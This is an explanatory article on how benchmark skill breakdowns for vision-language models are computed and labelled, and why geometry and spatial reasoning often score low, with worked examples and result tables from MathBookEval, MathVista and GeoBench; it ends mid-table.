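# Skill-by-skill benchmark scores for vision-language models, and why geometry and spatial reasoning often come out low

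## What does a skill breakdown show that an overall score hides?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples, and many papers call such models multimodal large language models. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers, and usually report one overall score, the share of questions a model got right. A skill breakdown gives a separate score for each group of questions that require the same skill or field of knowledge, such as algebra, probability, geometry or spatial tasks. These scores are often uneven, with geometry and spatial reasoning near the bottom.

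An overall score hides differences between skills because it is an average. Benchmark designers set the weights in that average, often unintentionally, by including more questions of some kinds than others.

### How the models read a picture, and how researchers score them

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a language model, and a small connector between them. Developers typically train the encoder and the language model separately and then join them (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026). The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connector converts these into the kind of numbers the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the converted patches and the question together as if they were all text (*Fitting Vision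 Adapters at Frontier Scales*, 2026). In experiments by Brown, Hoang and colleagues (*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, 2026), a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 patches. The language model receives visual details of a diagram, such as an angle or a tick mark, only through these patches.

A few recent models, such as Google's Gemma-4 12B, drop the encoder and feed barely processed pixels into the language model. Harwath and colleagues found that the accompanying text hardly changes Gemma's internal representation of a picture in the first 12 of its 48 layers, so those layers behave much like an encoder. Brown and colleagues trained models with and without an encoder on the same data and computing budget. The encoder-free models did worse on questions about images, even after the researchers added as many parameters as the encoder would have had.

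An item is one benchmark question, together with its correct answer and its figure, if it has one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 items that most people find easy. In one, a model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them (the answer is four). Geometry items usually require a model to read more from the figure. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model has to pick out points and lines, then relations such as parallel lines, then quantities such as lengths and angles, before it can deduce anything.

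Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but researchers often use another model to judge free-form answers. Kelly and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each final answer with a reference and return yes or no. When they had a second model audit the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. Some benchmarks in the survey by Yang and colleagues grade each step of the reasoning or require a solution that a computer can execute, but most check only the final answer. That method is easy and fairly reliable, but it doesn't show why an answer is wrong, such as whether the model misread a geometry diagram or made an arithmetic mistake.

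### The arithmetic behind every breakdown

Suppose a benchmark has N items, of which nₖ belong to skill k, and a model gets cₖ of those right. The overall score, the share of all items answered correctly, is the sum of the cₖ divided by N. Multiplying and dividing each term by nₖ gives

overall score = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ / nₖ)

or, in words, the sum over skills of the share of items in the skill times the accuracy on the skill. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, write the average in the same form. It is pure bookkeeping and always holds, provided each item counts under exactly one skill. If an item on the volume of a cone counts as both algebra and geometry, the shares add up to more than one and the equation fails.

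Take an invented benchmark of 100 items, 60 in algebra and 40 in geometry. Model A gets 54 of the algebra items right (90%) and 24 of the geometry items (60%). Model B gets 42 in algebra (70%) and 36 in geometry (90%). Both have 78 right answers, so both have an overall score of 78%. Now keep the skill accuracies as they are and change only the shares:

| Algebra / geometry items | Model A (90% / 60%) | Model B (70% / 90%) |
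|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 78% | 78% |
| 80 / 20 | 84% | 74% |
| 50 / 50 | 75% | 80% |
| 20 / 80 | 66% | 86% |

Both models are the same in every row, but A leads by 10 points in one and trails by 20 in another. They tie only because the split happens to be 60/40.

The pair of numbers in each model's column heading is its capability profile, the set of scores that shows which skills it is strong or weak in. The evaluation method *SkillEval* (2026) treats a profile as a list with one proficiency value per skill, which it estimates statistically instead of simply counting right answers. The 50/50 row gives the equal-weight average, the plain mean of the skill scores, in which each skill counts the same however many items it has. Equal weighting keeps item counts from affecting the average, but it is still a choice, since geometry and algebra need not be equally important.

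The share of questions testing each skill is one part of a benchmark's question mix, which also covers difficulty, answer format and whether questions need a figure. Benchmarks with similar names can have very different mixes. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a study of text benchmarks, found that more than half of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, is humanities and social science, while 76% of its Korean counterpart is science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that scores lower on the Korean test may be weaker in Korean, or just weaker in those subjects. The study also drew many 1,000-question tests from one pool, using four ways of setting the mix. Changing the method moved a model's English score by 3.4 points on average, and its Korean score by about 5.

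Kelly and colleagues group their items into 136 families of four close variants. Their strictest score is the probability that a model gets a whole family right, which means answering each of the four variants correctly on all four tries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 97.5% on the 40 families of mathematical and algorithmic tasks, 83.7% on the 18 reasoning and language families, 73.1% on the 27 spatial families and 69.9% on the 51 vision families. Weighted by number of families, these scores average 80.5%, which is the published overall figure. Weighting the four skills equally gives about 81%. Both averages hide the gap of almost 28 points between the mathematical and vision scores.

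The weighting of categories affects the ranking less in that study than the invented example might suggest. Giving the four categories equal weight leaves all 18 models in the same order. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score, or ties for it, in every category, so no reweighting of the categories can move it out of first place. Reweighting can reverse the order of two models only if each leads in at least one category. Gemini 4 Argon (76.6% overall) is almost 15 points better than GPT-6.1 Terra (76.4%) on reasoning and language, while Terra is almost 5 points better on vision. If the benchmark had four fewer of its 18 reasoning families and the category scores stayed the same, Terra would be 0.2 points ahead instead of 0.2 behind. The reasoning scores are also imprecise because they rest on so few families (the 95% interval for Terra's runs from 52% to 93%), so the overall scores aren't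 a good reason to choose one of these two models over the other.

In other evaluations, the choice of weights does change how models rank. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) combines several benchmarks of how AI affects its users. Weighting these benchmarks equally changed parts of the ranking, and leaving out either of two components reversed a close comparison.

### Geometry is a subject, spatial reasoning an ability

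Breakdowns often list geometry and spatial reasoning side by side, but they are different skills. Geometry here means the school and competition subject, which covers plane and solid figures, coordinates and transformations. The standards of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) in the United States divide it into four strands. Students analyse the properties of shapes and make arguments about them, describe locations with coordinates, apply transformations and symmetry, and use visualization, spatial reasoning and modelling to solve problems.

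Spatial reasoning means working out positions, orientations, shapes and movements, with or without mathematics. A robot arm needs it to reach around a cup, and a self-driving car needs it to judge where a cyclist will be. The survey *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes both uses. Education researchers commonly divide the ability into mental rotation (imagining an object turning), spatial orientation (imagining a scene from another position) and spatial visualization (imagining an object being folded, cut or otherwise altered).

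Geometry and spatial reasoning overlap in mathematics problems that can't be solved without picturing something, such as which flat pattern folds into a given cube, or what shape a slice through a cone has. *Do MLLMs Really Understand Space?* (2026) introduces a collection of more than 10,000 such problems. Other tasks need only one of the two skills. A student can find an unknown angle by applying a theorem to a written description, which takes geometry but no picturing, while stacking boxes takes spatial reasoning but no theorems.

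In children, at least, spatial ability is linked to mathematical performance well beyond geometry. Xu, Sun and Kong (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning and Its Contribution to Mathematical Performance Across Different Content Domains*, gave 816 Chinese fourth-graders a spatial test and a mathematics test. Spatial scores accounted for 31% of the variation in geometry scores and nearly as much, 27%, of the variation in number scores. This is a correlation among nine- and ten-year-olds, and it gives no reason to assume that skills are related in the same way in a language model. Still, it is a reason not to treat a low geometry score as a low spatial score, or the reverse.

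Benchmark labels don't always separate school geometry from spatial reasoning. One subcategory that Kelly and colleagues place under "Spatial & Positional" covers "understanding geometry, shapes, and how objects fit together". A reader who wants to know how a model does on school geometry has to look at the individual test items.

### Who uses breakdowns

A skill breakdown is most directly useful for choosing a model for a job. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* gives the example of a hypothetical company that wants a legal chatbot, and builds a test from items on legal knowledge that require reasoning and free-form answers. Of the 15 models compared, the model that ranked first on a general mix of items ranked second on the legal test, behind a smaller model from the same family.

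Some systems choose a model separately for each question, which is called routing. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) sent each question to whichever of three models had the best record on the skills it required. The three models had nearly equal overall accuracy but differed widely on particular skills, and routing raised accuracy by about 3% over using a single model. The gain is modest, but it was measured on questions that had not been used to compute the records, so the records were somewhat predictive of performance on new questions.

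Skill-based routing is limited by its list of skills. Topaz, the system in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026), builds its model profiles by dividing each benchmark's score among eight skills, in proportions that a language model proposes. For MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, the proportions are 30% mathematics, 30% logic and 40% factual knowledge. None of the eight skills is visual or spatial. A model that reasons well but reads diagrams badly would lose marks in mathematics, logic and knowledge, and its profile would not show that the weakness was in reading diagrams.

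Developers can also use a breakdown to decide what to train on next. Moayeri and colleagues suggest searching existing items by skill to help assemble training sets for a model's weakest skills. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* describes giving one model's connector extra training on examples of specific visual tasks while leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged.

An overall score can also make a model's ability seem more general than it is. If a biology benchmark is mostly microbiology, Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out, a model that is good only at microbiology would seem good at biology in general. They propose reporting a second number, Harmony, alongside the average. It gives each part of the benchmark a weight that grows with the part's size and shrinks as its accuracy departs from the overall mean, then measures how evenly the weight is spread, on a scale from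 0 to 1. When they removed some of the over-represented items, accuracy shifted significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony and stayed about the same on those with high Harmony.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a single capability number to each model and finds that it predicts scores on many different benchmarks well. To the extent that models better at one skill are also better at the others, a breakdown adds little. But the same paper describes an analysis by Burnham that found a second pattern, half-jokingly named "Claudiness": strong coding together with weak vision and mathematics, a combination common in Anthropic's Claude models. Traces of this pattern remain a year later. Among the nine best models tested by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 has the lowest score both on vision and on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. A single number is therefore a good guide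 to which model is stronger overall, but part of what it leaves out is in vision and mathematics, and geometry problems with diagrams involve both.

A breakdown may put a model's geometry score 30 points below its algebra score, as with Model A. The gap may be real, or it might shrink if the test had more geometry items and they were no harder than the algebra items and no more dependent on a figure. If the gap is real, the remaining question is what causes it.

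## How are questions sorted into skills?

A skill breakdown groups questions by labels that a person or a model has attached to each one. Many questions need more than one skill, and the labelling method determines which skill a wrong answer counts against. The same answers can therefore produce different skill profiles under different labelling methods.

### One topic label per item

The simplest method assigns each question one topic from a short list. *M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,747 multiple-choice problems from the Kangaroo competition, a mathematics contest for school students. A vision-language model received each problem, with any figure, and an instruction to reply only with the name of one of five classes: geometry, algebra, arithmetic, logic, or combinatorics and probability. Geometry was the largest class, with 603 problems, and algebra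 was the smallest, with 178.

Labeling a question with a model takes one very short reply. Expert labels cost far more, and Moayeri and colleagues point out that the cost rises with both the number and the difficulty of the questions. As a result, few benchmarks have expert labels, and each of those uses its own categories, which makes it hard to pool questions across benchmarks.

Torres-Camps and colleagues checked the model's labels against human labels on 48 problems, six from each of the contest's eight levels. They report "strong agreement" but give no figure. If about 6% of all labels were wrong, 48 randomly chosen labels would still all be right about 5% of the time (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05), so even 48 matches would be compatible with roughly 100 wrong labels in the whole benchmark. With 43 matches, the 95% interval for the agreement rate would run from about 78% to 95%.

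The check is even less informative about single classes. A sample of 48 with the same mix as the benchmark would contain about 17 geometry problems and only five algebra problems. By the same calculation, even if all five algebra labels were correct, that would be compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. A check of this size can show that the labelling basically works, but not that the line between, say, geometry and logic is in the right place.

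Random labelling errors make skills look more alike. In the invented example above, Model A scores 90% in algebra and 60% in geometry. If a tenth of the items under each heading belong under the other, the measured scores are 87% and 63%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. Systematic errors can widen a gap instead. For example, if the labelling model tends to label any problem with a diagram as geometry, some algebra problems will count towards the geometry score. A model that is bad at reading diagrams can then get a lower geometry score because of problems that don't test geometry.

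### A label for every step

Most problems need several pieces of knowledge, but a single label records only one. Qiao, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore label each step of the solution in *We-Math 2.0*. Their benchmark, MathBookEval, has 1,000 problems, 600 from five older benchmarks and 400 new. The labels come from a list of 491 "knowledge points", such as the definition of the slope of a line. Experts drafted one version of the list from textbooks, Wikipedia and national curricula. In parallel, OpenAI's GPT-4o tagged 30,000 existing problems with topics, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar tags into a second version, which the experts used to revise their own. The finished list is a tree with four domains at the top: geometry, algebra, probability and statistics, and "fundamental skills" such as arithmetic.

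At least two experts independently write out a full solution to each problem and tie every step to a knowledge point. A problem stays in the benchmark only if the experts' knowledge points match exactly at every step. The number of steps is also a measure of a problem's depth. In this benchmark, 62% of the problems take one to three steps, and 7.8% take seven to ten.

One problem in the project's training data is about the length of an arc. Any one-label scheme would count it as geometry, but its knowledge points include arithmetic with whole numbers and fractions, so a model could get it wrong without being weak in geometry.

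The method takes a lot of expert work, because two experts must fully solve every problem, including those later discarded. The matching rule makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also changes the mix of problems. If two experts independently have a 95% chance of choosing the same knowledge point at each step, a three-step problem has an 86% chance of being kept (0.95³), and an eight-step problem has a 66% chance (0.95⁸). The rule also tends to remove problems with more than one natural solution, which probably affects geometry in particular, where one person may use coordinates and another similar triangles. Qiao and colleagues wrote some of the new problems specifically to add depth, which makes up for the lost long problems but not for the lost variety in methods. They don't report how many problems the rule removed.

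The number of problems also limits how finely the results can be reported. A thousand problems with three or four steps each give only about seven labelled steps per knowledge point, too few for a meaningful score on most of them. The published breakdowns go no finer than the four domains and their 13 subdomains. The domain scores are consistent with a split of 570 geometry, 256 algebra, 106 probability and 68 fundamental-skills problems, which adds up to 1,000. Each problem therefore appears to count under only one domain, which would make the domain breakdown single-label, though the labels behind it are unusually careful.

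### Skills recovered from a model's solutions

Moayeri and colleagues replaced the experts with GPT-4o. They took about 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks, 11 of which include images, and had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each item, using a single skill per step. After each step, GPT-4o listed several names for the skill, from broad to narrow. For reading a treble clef in a picture of sheet music, the names include "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". Broad names give steadier scores because they cover many items, but narrow names are more informative.

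This produced 128,000 different skill names. The researchers merged near-duplicates, such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation", by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. The result was 332 groups, called skill-slices, each containing at least 100 items that share a skill. A slice can draw on several benchmarks, so a skill that is rare in each of them may still have enough items for a score. Having the model write out solutions takes more computation than asking it for a list of skills, but it yielded about ten skills per item instead of six.

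A model that can't solve an item might also fail to name the skills that item requires. To test this, the researchers mixed the listed skills with an equal number drawn at random from other items and asked three other models which were relevant. The random skills were included to detect a checker that approves everything. The checkers judged 94.1% of the listed skills relevant, and people who reviewed 640 skills approved 95.7%. The rate was about the same whether or not GPT-4o had solved the item. In the paper's sheet-music example, GPT-4o misreads the notes but still lists the right skills, because the question requires reading notes either way.

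A relevance check doesn't detect skills that are missing from the list. Moayeri and colleagues accept that their lists may be incomplete, but argue that random omissions do no harm. Omissions may not be random for spatial questions. For example, a language model might solve a cube-folding problem by tracking in words which faces touch, so its written solution would not mention the mental picturing that most people would do.

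In the best-known result, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models in mid-2024, had overall accuracies within 0.4% of one another. Yet Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. These differences are among the most extreme in hundreds of slices, and selecting the extremes tends to exaggerate the true gaps.

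The routing experiment is better evidence that the differences are real, because it used all the large slices, not just the most extreme ones. It used the same labels to choose which of the three models should answer each question. Each model's score for a question was its average accuracy on the skills involved, weighted toward the narrower skills, and the question went to the model with the highest score. This method produced the gain of about 3%. On MathVista, the only one of the 12 benchmarks devoted to mathematics, routing reached 55.5%, compared with 51.8% for picking a model at random and 56.1% for using Gemini for every question. In visual mathematics, the labels seem to have been useful for little more than identifying Gemini as the strongest of the three.

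The main problem with long lists of skills is that one wrong answer on a question with ten skills lowers the score on all ten. A model that can't read musical notes will also look weak at whatever else sheet-music questions require. To test skills separately, the researchers turned the conclusions of individual steps into short questions, so "The notes are B and E" became "What are the notes?" Each model answered five times. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills where they had low accuracy on the full questions requiring that skill (a correlation of −0.675 across 60 skills), which supports the skill scores. However, this test doesn't detect errors when a model gives the same wrong answer all five times.

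### Capability trees

Skill-slices overlap, and there are hundreds of them. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead arranges a benchmark's items in a tree, with broad capabilities near the top and specific ones further down. A language model reads each question with its correct solution and writes one phrase describing the skill required. An embedding model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then splits the items into two to ten groups and keeps splitting each group until it reaches single items. Finally, the language model writes a description of each group from the descriptions of the groups below it.

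Once the tree exists, anyone who knows which questions a model got right can compute its accuracy at every branch. On MATH, a text benchmark of math problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles", a category no one had to define in advance.

The method finds weaknesses by looking for branches where accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are also below the threshold, and otherwise looks further down. If a model is poor at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, the method should report abstract algebra and not algebra as a whole. The tests don't correct for the number of branches, so the method will flag some branches by chance. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing for this when setting the threshold.

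Two earlier methods cost about 8 and 20 times as much in language model use as this one to find 20 weaknesses on MATH. Some evidence also suggests that the weaknesses are real. Training a small Llama model on problems generated to target its weaknesses raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training it on the same number of general mathematics problems.

A low score on a branch doesn't always mean the model is weak. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on the tree's branch about ethical and sensitive communication. That branch contained many toxic requests, and voters preferred the models that complied.

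Like a topic label, a tree puts a mixed item in only one place, even if it belongs equally well in two, because each item has one description. That description also depends on which correct solution the language model was given. The published method works only on text, and Zeng and colleagues leave images to future work. Applying it to geometry problems with diagrams would need a labelling model that can read the diagrams.

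### Rating how much of each skill an item needs

Topic labels, skill lists and trees record which skills an item needs but not how much of each. For example, finding the third angle of a triangle and proving an olympiad theorem are both labelled geometry. ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), also records the amount. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes it as a collection of items from public benchmarks, each rated on several scales of cognitive and knowledge demand. Language models assign the ratings using written rubrics that define the levels of each scale. The ratings describe what a fully competent solver would need, so they don't depend on which models have taken the test and can be compared across unrelated benchmarks.

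The ratings can then help predict whether a given model will get a given item right. One of the predictors Zhou and colleagues use is logistic regression, which in its general form is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b₁d₁ − b₂d₂ − …)))

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the item's demand ratings, a sets the model's general level, and each b measures how quickly the model's chances fall as the corresponding demand rises. A model with a spatial weakness would have a large b for spatial demand. The weakness could show up even if no item was purely spatial, as long as spatial demand varied separately from the other demands. If every item with a high spatial rating also has a high algebra rating, no calculation can separate the effects of the two demands.

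Demand ratings take more work than topic labels because they need a carefully written rubric and a separate judgement for every scale. They can also go wrong if what makes an item demanding for people isn't what makes it hard for a model. In M3Kang, most models did better on figure problems meant for older students than on those meant for younger ones, which gives some reason for concern.

### One wrong answer, counted five ways

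Suppose a figure shows a right triangle with legs marked x and x + 7 and a hypotenuse of 13, and the question asks for its area. By the Pythagorean theorem, x² + (x + 7)² = 169, which simplifies to x² + 7x − 60 = 0. This factors as (x − 5)(x + 12) = 0, so the legs are 5 and 12 and the area is 30. Suppose a model reads the figure correctly and sets up the right equation, but makes a purely algebraic error by swapping the signs when factoring. It gets x = 12, takes the legs to be 12 and 19, and answers 114.

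| Method | Likely record for this item | Where the wrong answer counts |
|---|---|---|
| One topic label | Geometry | Geometry only |
| Capability tree | "Applying the Pythagorean theorem to find side lengths" | One branch, probably under geometry |
| Multiple labels | Geometry and algebra | Both, in full |
| Step labels | Pythagorean theorem, quadratic equations, area of a triangle | Algebra, but only if someone grades the steps |
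| Demand ratings | For example, geometry 2 and algebra 3 | Lowers the estimates for both, by amounts that depend on the other items |

Suppose a model misses a geometry question because of an algebra mistake. If the question is labeled only as geometry, the error is counted against geometry. If it has both labels, the error is counted against both skills. Step labels could locate the error exactly, but MathBookEval doesn't use them this way because it scores only final answers. With demand ratings, which rate how much of each skill a question requires, one answer provides very little evidence. But if the model also fails algebra questions that involve no geometry, and does well on geometry questions with easy algebra, the fitted skill estimates will show that algebra is the weakness.

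These differences can create an apparent gap between skills that a model is equally good at. For example, a test might have 40 pure algebra items, 40 pure geometry items and 20 mixed ones like the triangle. Suppose a model gets the algebra in any item right 80% of the time and the geometry right 80% of the time, independently. It scores 80% on both kinds of pure item and 64% on the mixed ones, where both parts have to be right. If all the mixed items are labeled "geometry", the model's geometry score is (32 + 12.8) / 60, or about 75%, against 80% for algebra, so it appears slightly weaker at geometry. Giving the mixed items both labels removes the gap, but both scores are then about 75%, which is too low. A method based on demands can avoid both errors because it accounts for items with two demands being harder than items with one.

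### Topics and mental operations

In one M3Kang problem, someone draws a closed path on a rectangular prism and then unfolds it, and the solver must pick which of several unfolded patterns is impossible. The topic is geometry, as in the triangle problem, but the work is almost entirely different. The solver has to imagine folding a flat pattern back into a solid, whereas the triangle problem takes a theorem and some algebra.

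A topic is what an item is about, and a mental operation is something the solver does to answer it. Moayeri and colleagues similarly distinguish an item's "attributes" from the skills it needs, and they tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They took 20 skills from one benchmark and searched another for items that need them. Searching by skill labels returned relevant items more often than searching by content labels or by the text and image themselves, with precision 18% to 45.5% higher. GPT-4o both wrote the skill labels and judged the results, which may have favoured the skill labels somewhat.

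Topics and operations cut across each other, so a weakness in one can nearly vanish in a breakdown by the other. Here are invented results for one model on 200 items:

| | Solver must picture a movement | No picturing needed | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 12 of 30 (40%) | 63 of 70 (90%) | 75% |
| Other topics | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 80% |
| All items | 40% | 90% | 77.5% |

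The model scores 5 points lower on geometry when questions are sorted by topic, which seems like a small gap. When they are sorted by the operation they require, it scores 50 points lower on those that involve picturing a movement, including some outside geometry, such as a logic puzzle about a rolling die. Both breakdowns are correct. A school choosing a geometry tutor needs the score by topic, and a developer who wants to fix the model needs the score by operation.

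Operations are harder to label. One of MathBookEval's knowledge points is the section of a cone, which includes the fact that a cut parallel to the base makes a circle. A solver may remember that fact or picture the cut, but the label is the same either way. Names of operations can also be vague. In the instructions that Moayeri and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the sample solution uses "spatial reasoning" for finding where notes sit on a musical stave, which is a very different task from folding a prism.

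M3Kang and MathBookEval report their results by topic, so readers can't tell from a low geometry score alone whether a model has trouble with theorems, reading diagrams or picturing solids.

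## What do breakdowns of visual mathematics find?

Models often score low in geometry, but not on every benchmark. The gap is clearest on MathBookEval, the benchmark with expert labels on every solution step. All 11 vision-language models that Qiao and colleagues tested on it scored 10 to 26 points lower in geometry than in algebra. On the older MathVista, however, geometry was the second-best of seven skills for one strong model. In 2026 results on olympiad problems, geometry and discrete mathematics are roughly tied for the lowest score.

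### Geometry and algebra in MathBookEval

The 600 older problems in MathBookEval come from MathVista and MathVerse (150 each) and from MATH-Vision, We-Math and DynaMath (100 each). All 1,000 problems are multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank. Each model was instructed to describe its thinking briefly and then answer, and nearly all had a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply. A longer solution would be cut off before its final answer and counted as wrong. GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own.

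| Model | Fundamental skills | Probability and statistics | Geometry | Algebra | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 57.6 | 44.2 | 67.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4V | 36.8 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.9 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.1 | 58.5 | 38.8 | 60.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.3 | 49.1 | 29.1 | 49.6 | 36.9 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 50.0 | 64.2 | 42.6 | 67.6 | 51.8 |
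| InternVL2.5-8B | 33.8 | 46.2 | 31.4 | 50.0 | 37.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 38.2 | 52.8 | 37.0 | 53.5 | 43.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 36.8 | 41.5 | 24.9 | 41.0 | 31.6 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 26.5 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 28.9 | 22.2 |
| MathBook-7B | 57.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 63.3 | 50.4 |

MathBook-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B further trained on the project's own problems. The others date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are for an earlier generation of models.

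Qiao and colleagues don't publish the number of problems in each domain, so the split given earlier (68 in fundamental skills, 106 in probability and statistics, 570 in geometry and 256 in algebra) has to be worked out from the scores. Each score is a whole number of right answers divided by the number of problems. GPT-4o's 44.2% in geometry fits 252 right answers out of 570, for example, while no whole number out of 569 or 571 rounds to 44.2%. With the whole split, GPT-4o's right answers add up to

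23 + 61 + 252 + 172 = 508

out of 1,000, which matches its overall score of 50.8%. The same counts reproduce the overall scores of all 11 models. They also reproduce 43 of the 44 domain scores exactly. The exception is GPT-4o's 57.6% in probability, where 61 out of 106 rounds to 57.5%.

These counts are inferred from the scores, and the method can be checked only against the three levels of solution length. There it gives 621, 307 and 72 problems, while the published shares are 62.0%, 30.2% and 7.8%, a difference of at most six problems per level. If the domain counts were off by that much, geometry would still make up well over half of the benchmark and largely determine a model's overall score.

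Qiao and colleagues conclude that models tend to do well in algebra and fundamental skills and badly in geometry. Algebra was indeed the best domain for nine of the 11 models, and all 11 did better in it than in geometry. But the scores don't support calling fundamental skills a strength, since every model did worse on them than on algebra, and all but GLM-4V-9B did worse on them than on probability and statistics.

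GPT-4o fits the summary least well because its weakest domain was fundamental skills, 10 points below geometry. It solved two fewer fundamental-skills problems than the older GPT-4V, although it did better in the other three domains. GPT-4V was weak in both fundamental skills and geometry, with geometry 3 points lower. Geometry was last for all nine open models, but for two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B, one more mistake among the 68 fundamental-skills problems would have put that domain last instead. A more accurate summary is that these models were relatively good at algebra and probability, and weaker at geometry and usually at fundamental skills too.

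Larger models scored higher in both geometry and algebra, but the gap between the two subjects did not always narrow. Geometry scores rose from 29.1% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 52.1% for the 72-billion-parameter version, while algebra scores rose from 49.6% to 68.8%, so the gap shrank by about 4 points. For InternVL2.5, the gap grew from about 19 points in the 8-billion-parameter version to about 25 in the 78-billion-parameter version.

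Longer solutions alone can't explain the gap between algebra and geometry. GPT-4o solved 52.8% of the problems with one to three steps and 41.7% of those with seven to ten. If accuracy depended only on which of these length groups a problem was in, the gap would be 11 points even with all the algebra problems in the shortest group and all the geometry problems in the longest. The actual gap is 23 points. For the other ten models, too, the gap between algebra and geometry is larger than the gap between short and long solutions.

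Within geometry, Qiao and colleagues found the lowest scores in solid geometry (three-dimensional figures) and analytic geometry (figures described with coordinates and equations). They attribute this to more complex figures and more advanced reasoning, but their results don't separate the two. Few other benchmarks can confirm the result for analytic geometry. According to *FormalAnalyticGeo* (2026), analytic geometry makes up less than 1% of GeoEval, one of the few collections that explicitly include it. The only large collection on conic sections (curves such as ellipses and parabolas) has 10,861 problems but no diagrams.

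### Geometry near the top in MathVista

MathVista combines 28 earlier datasets into 6,141 problems, whose images include charts, photographs and geometry diagrams. *GeoGPT4V* (Cai, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for seven skills on the 1,000 problems with public answers. The counts in the table below are again inferred from the percentages.

| Skill | Problems (inferred) | InternVL 40B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V 13B |
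|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 353 | 63.2 | 24.9 | 31.2 |
| Geometry | 239 | 61.1 | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Statistics | 301 | 60.8 | 22.6 | 26.9 |
| Science | 122 | 55.7 | 39.3 | 41.8 |
| Algebra | 281 | 54.5 | 27.4 | 28.8 |
| Numeric common sense | 144 | 48.6 | 25.0 | 26.4 |
| Logic | 37 | 16.2 | 18.9 | 10.8 |

Logic was the weakest skill for all three models, though it was tested on only 37 problems. InternVL-Chat-V1.2-Plus solved six of them. Its geometry score was almost 7 points above its algebra score, the reverse of the order in MathBookEval. The two weaker models scored 1 to 4 points lower in geometry than in algebra. GPT-4V, the leading commercial model at the time, scored 51.0% in geometry and 49.9% overall, so geometry was about average for it.

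The gaps may be smaller partly because MathVista problems can have several skill labels, which tends to make skill scores more similar, as in the earlier example with mixed items. Its 1,000 problems have 1,477 skill labels in total. A training experiment by Cai and colleagues fits this explanation. After they trained LLaVA-1.5 13B on about 24,000 problems, most of them in geometry, its score rose by 13 points in geometry, 8 in algebra and 3 in arithmetic. The training could also have taught the model some algebra directly, so the result doesn't prove that overlapping labels caused the algebra gain.

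InternVL scored 10 points higher than GPT-4V on MathVista's geometry problems but did worse than GPT-4V on the harder ones in MATH-Vision, which come from competitions. There it averaged 10.6% across the nine subjects that Cai and colleagues count as geometry, 12 points below GPT-4V's 22.7%. InternVL's developers had fine-tuned it on 12 million examples, which may have resembled MathVista's problems more than MATH-Vision's.

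### Six tasks within geometry

*GeoBench* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits geometry into six tasks and tests each separately, with 1,021 multiple-choice questions in all. A program called TrustGeoGen generates the underlying problems. It starts from a simple figure, adds points and lines, and applies theorems to derive new facts, recording every deduction. The researchers use that record to write questions about the solution as well as the figure.

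For example, a question about numbers asks which length or angle the model can read off the figure, and a wrong option might name the right segment but misstate its length. A question about planning gives the conclusion and asks which facts a solver has to establish just before it. Guessing would get about 25% right on each task. Five experts with doctorates split the questions among themselves to provide a human comparison.

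| Task | Questions | Experts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a number off the figure | 168 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
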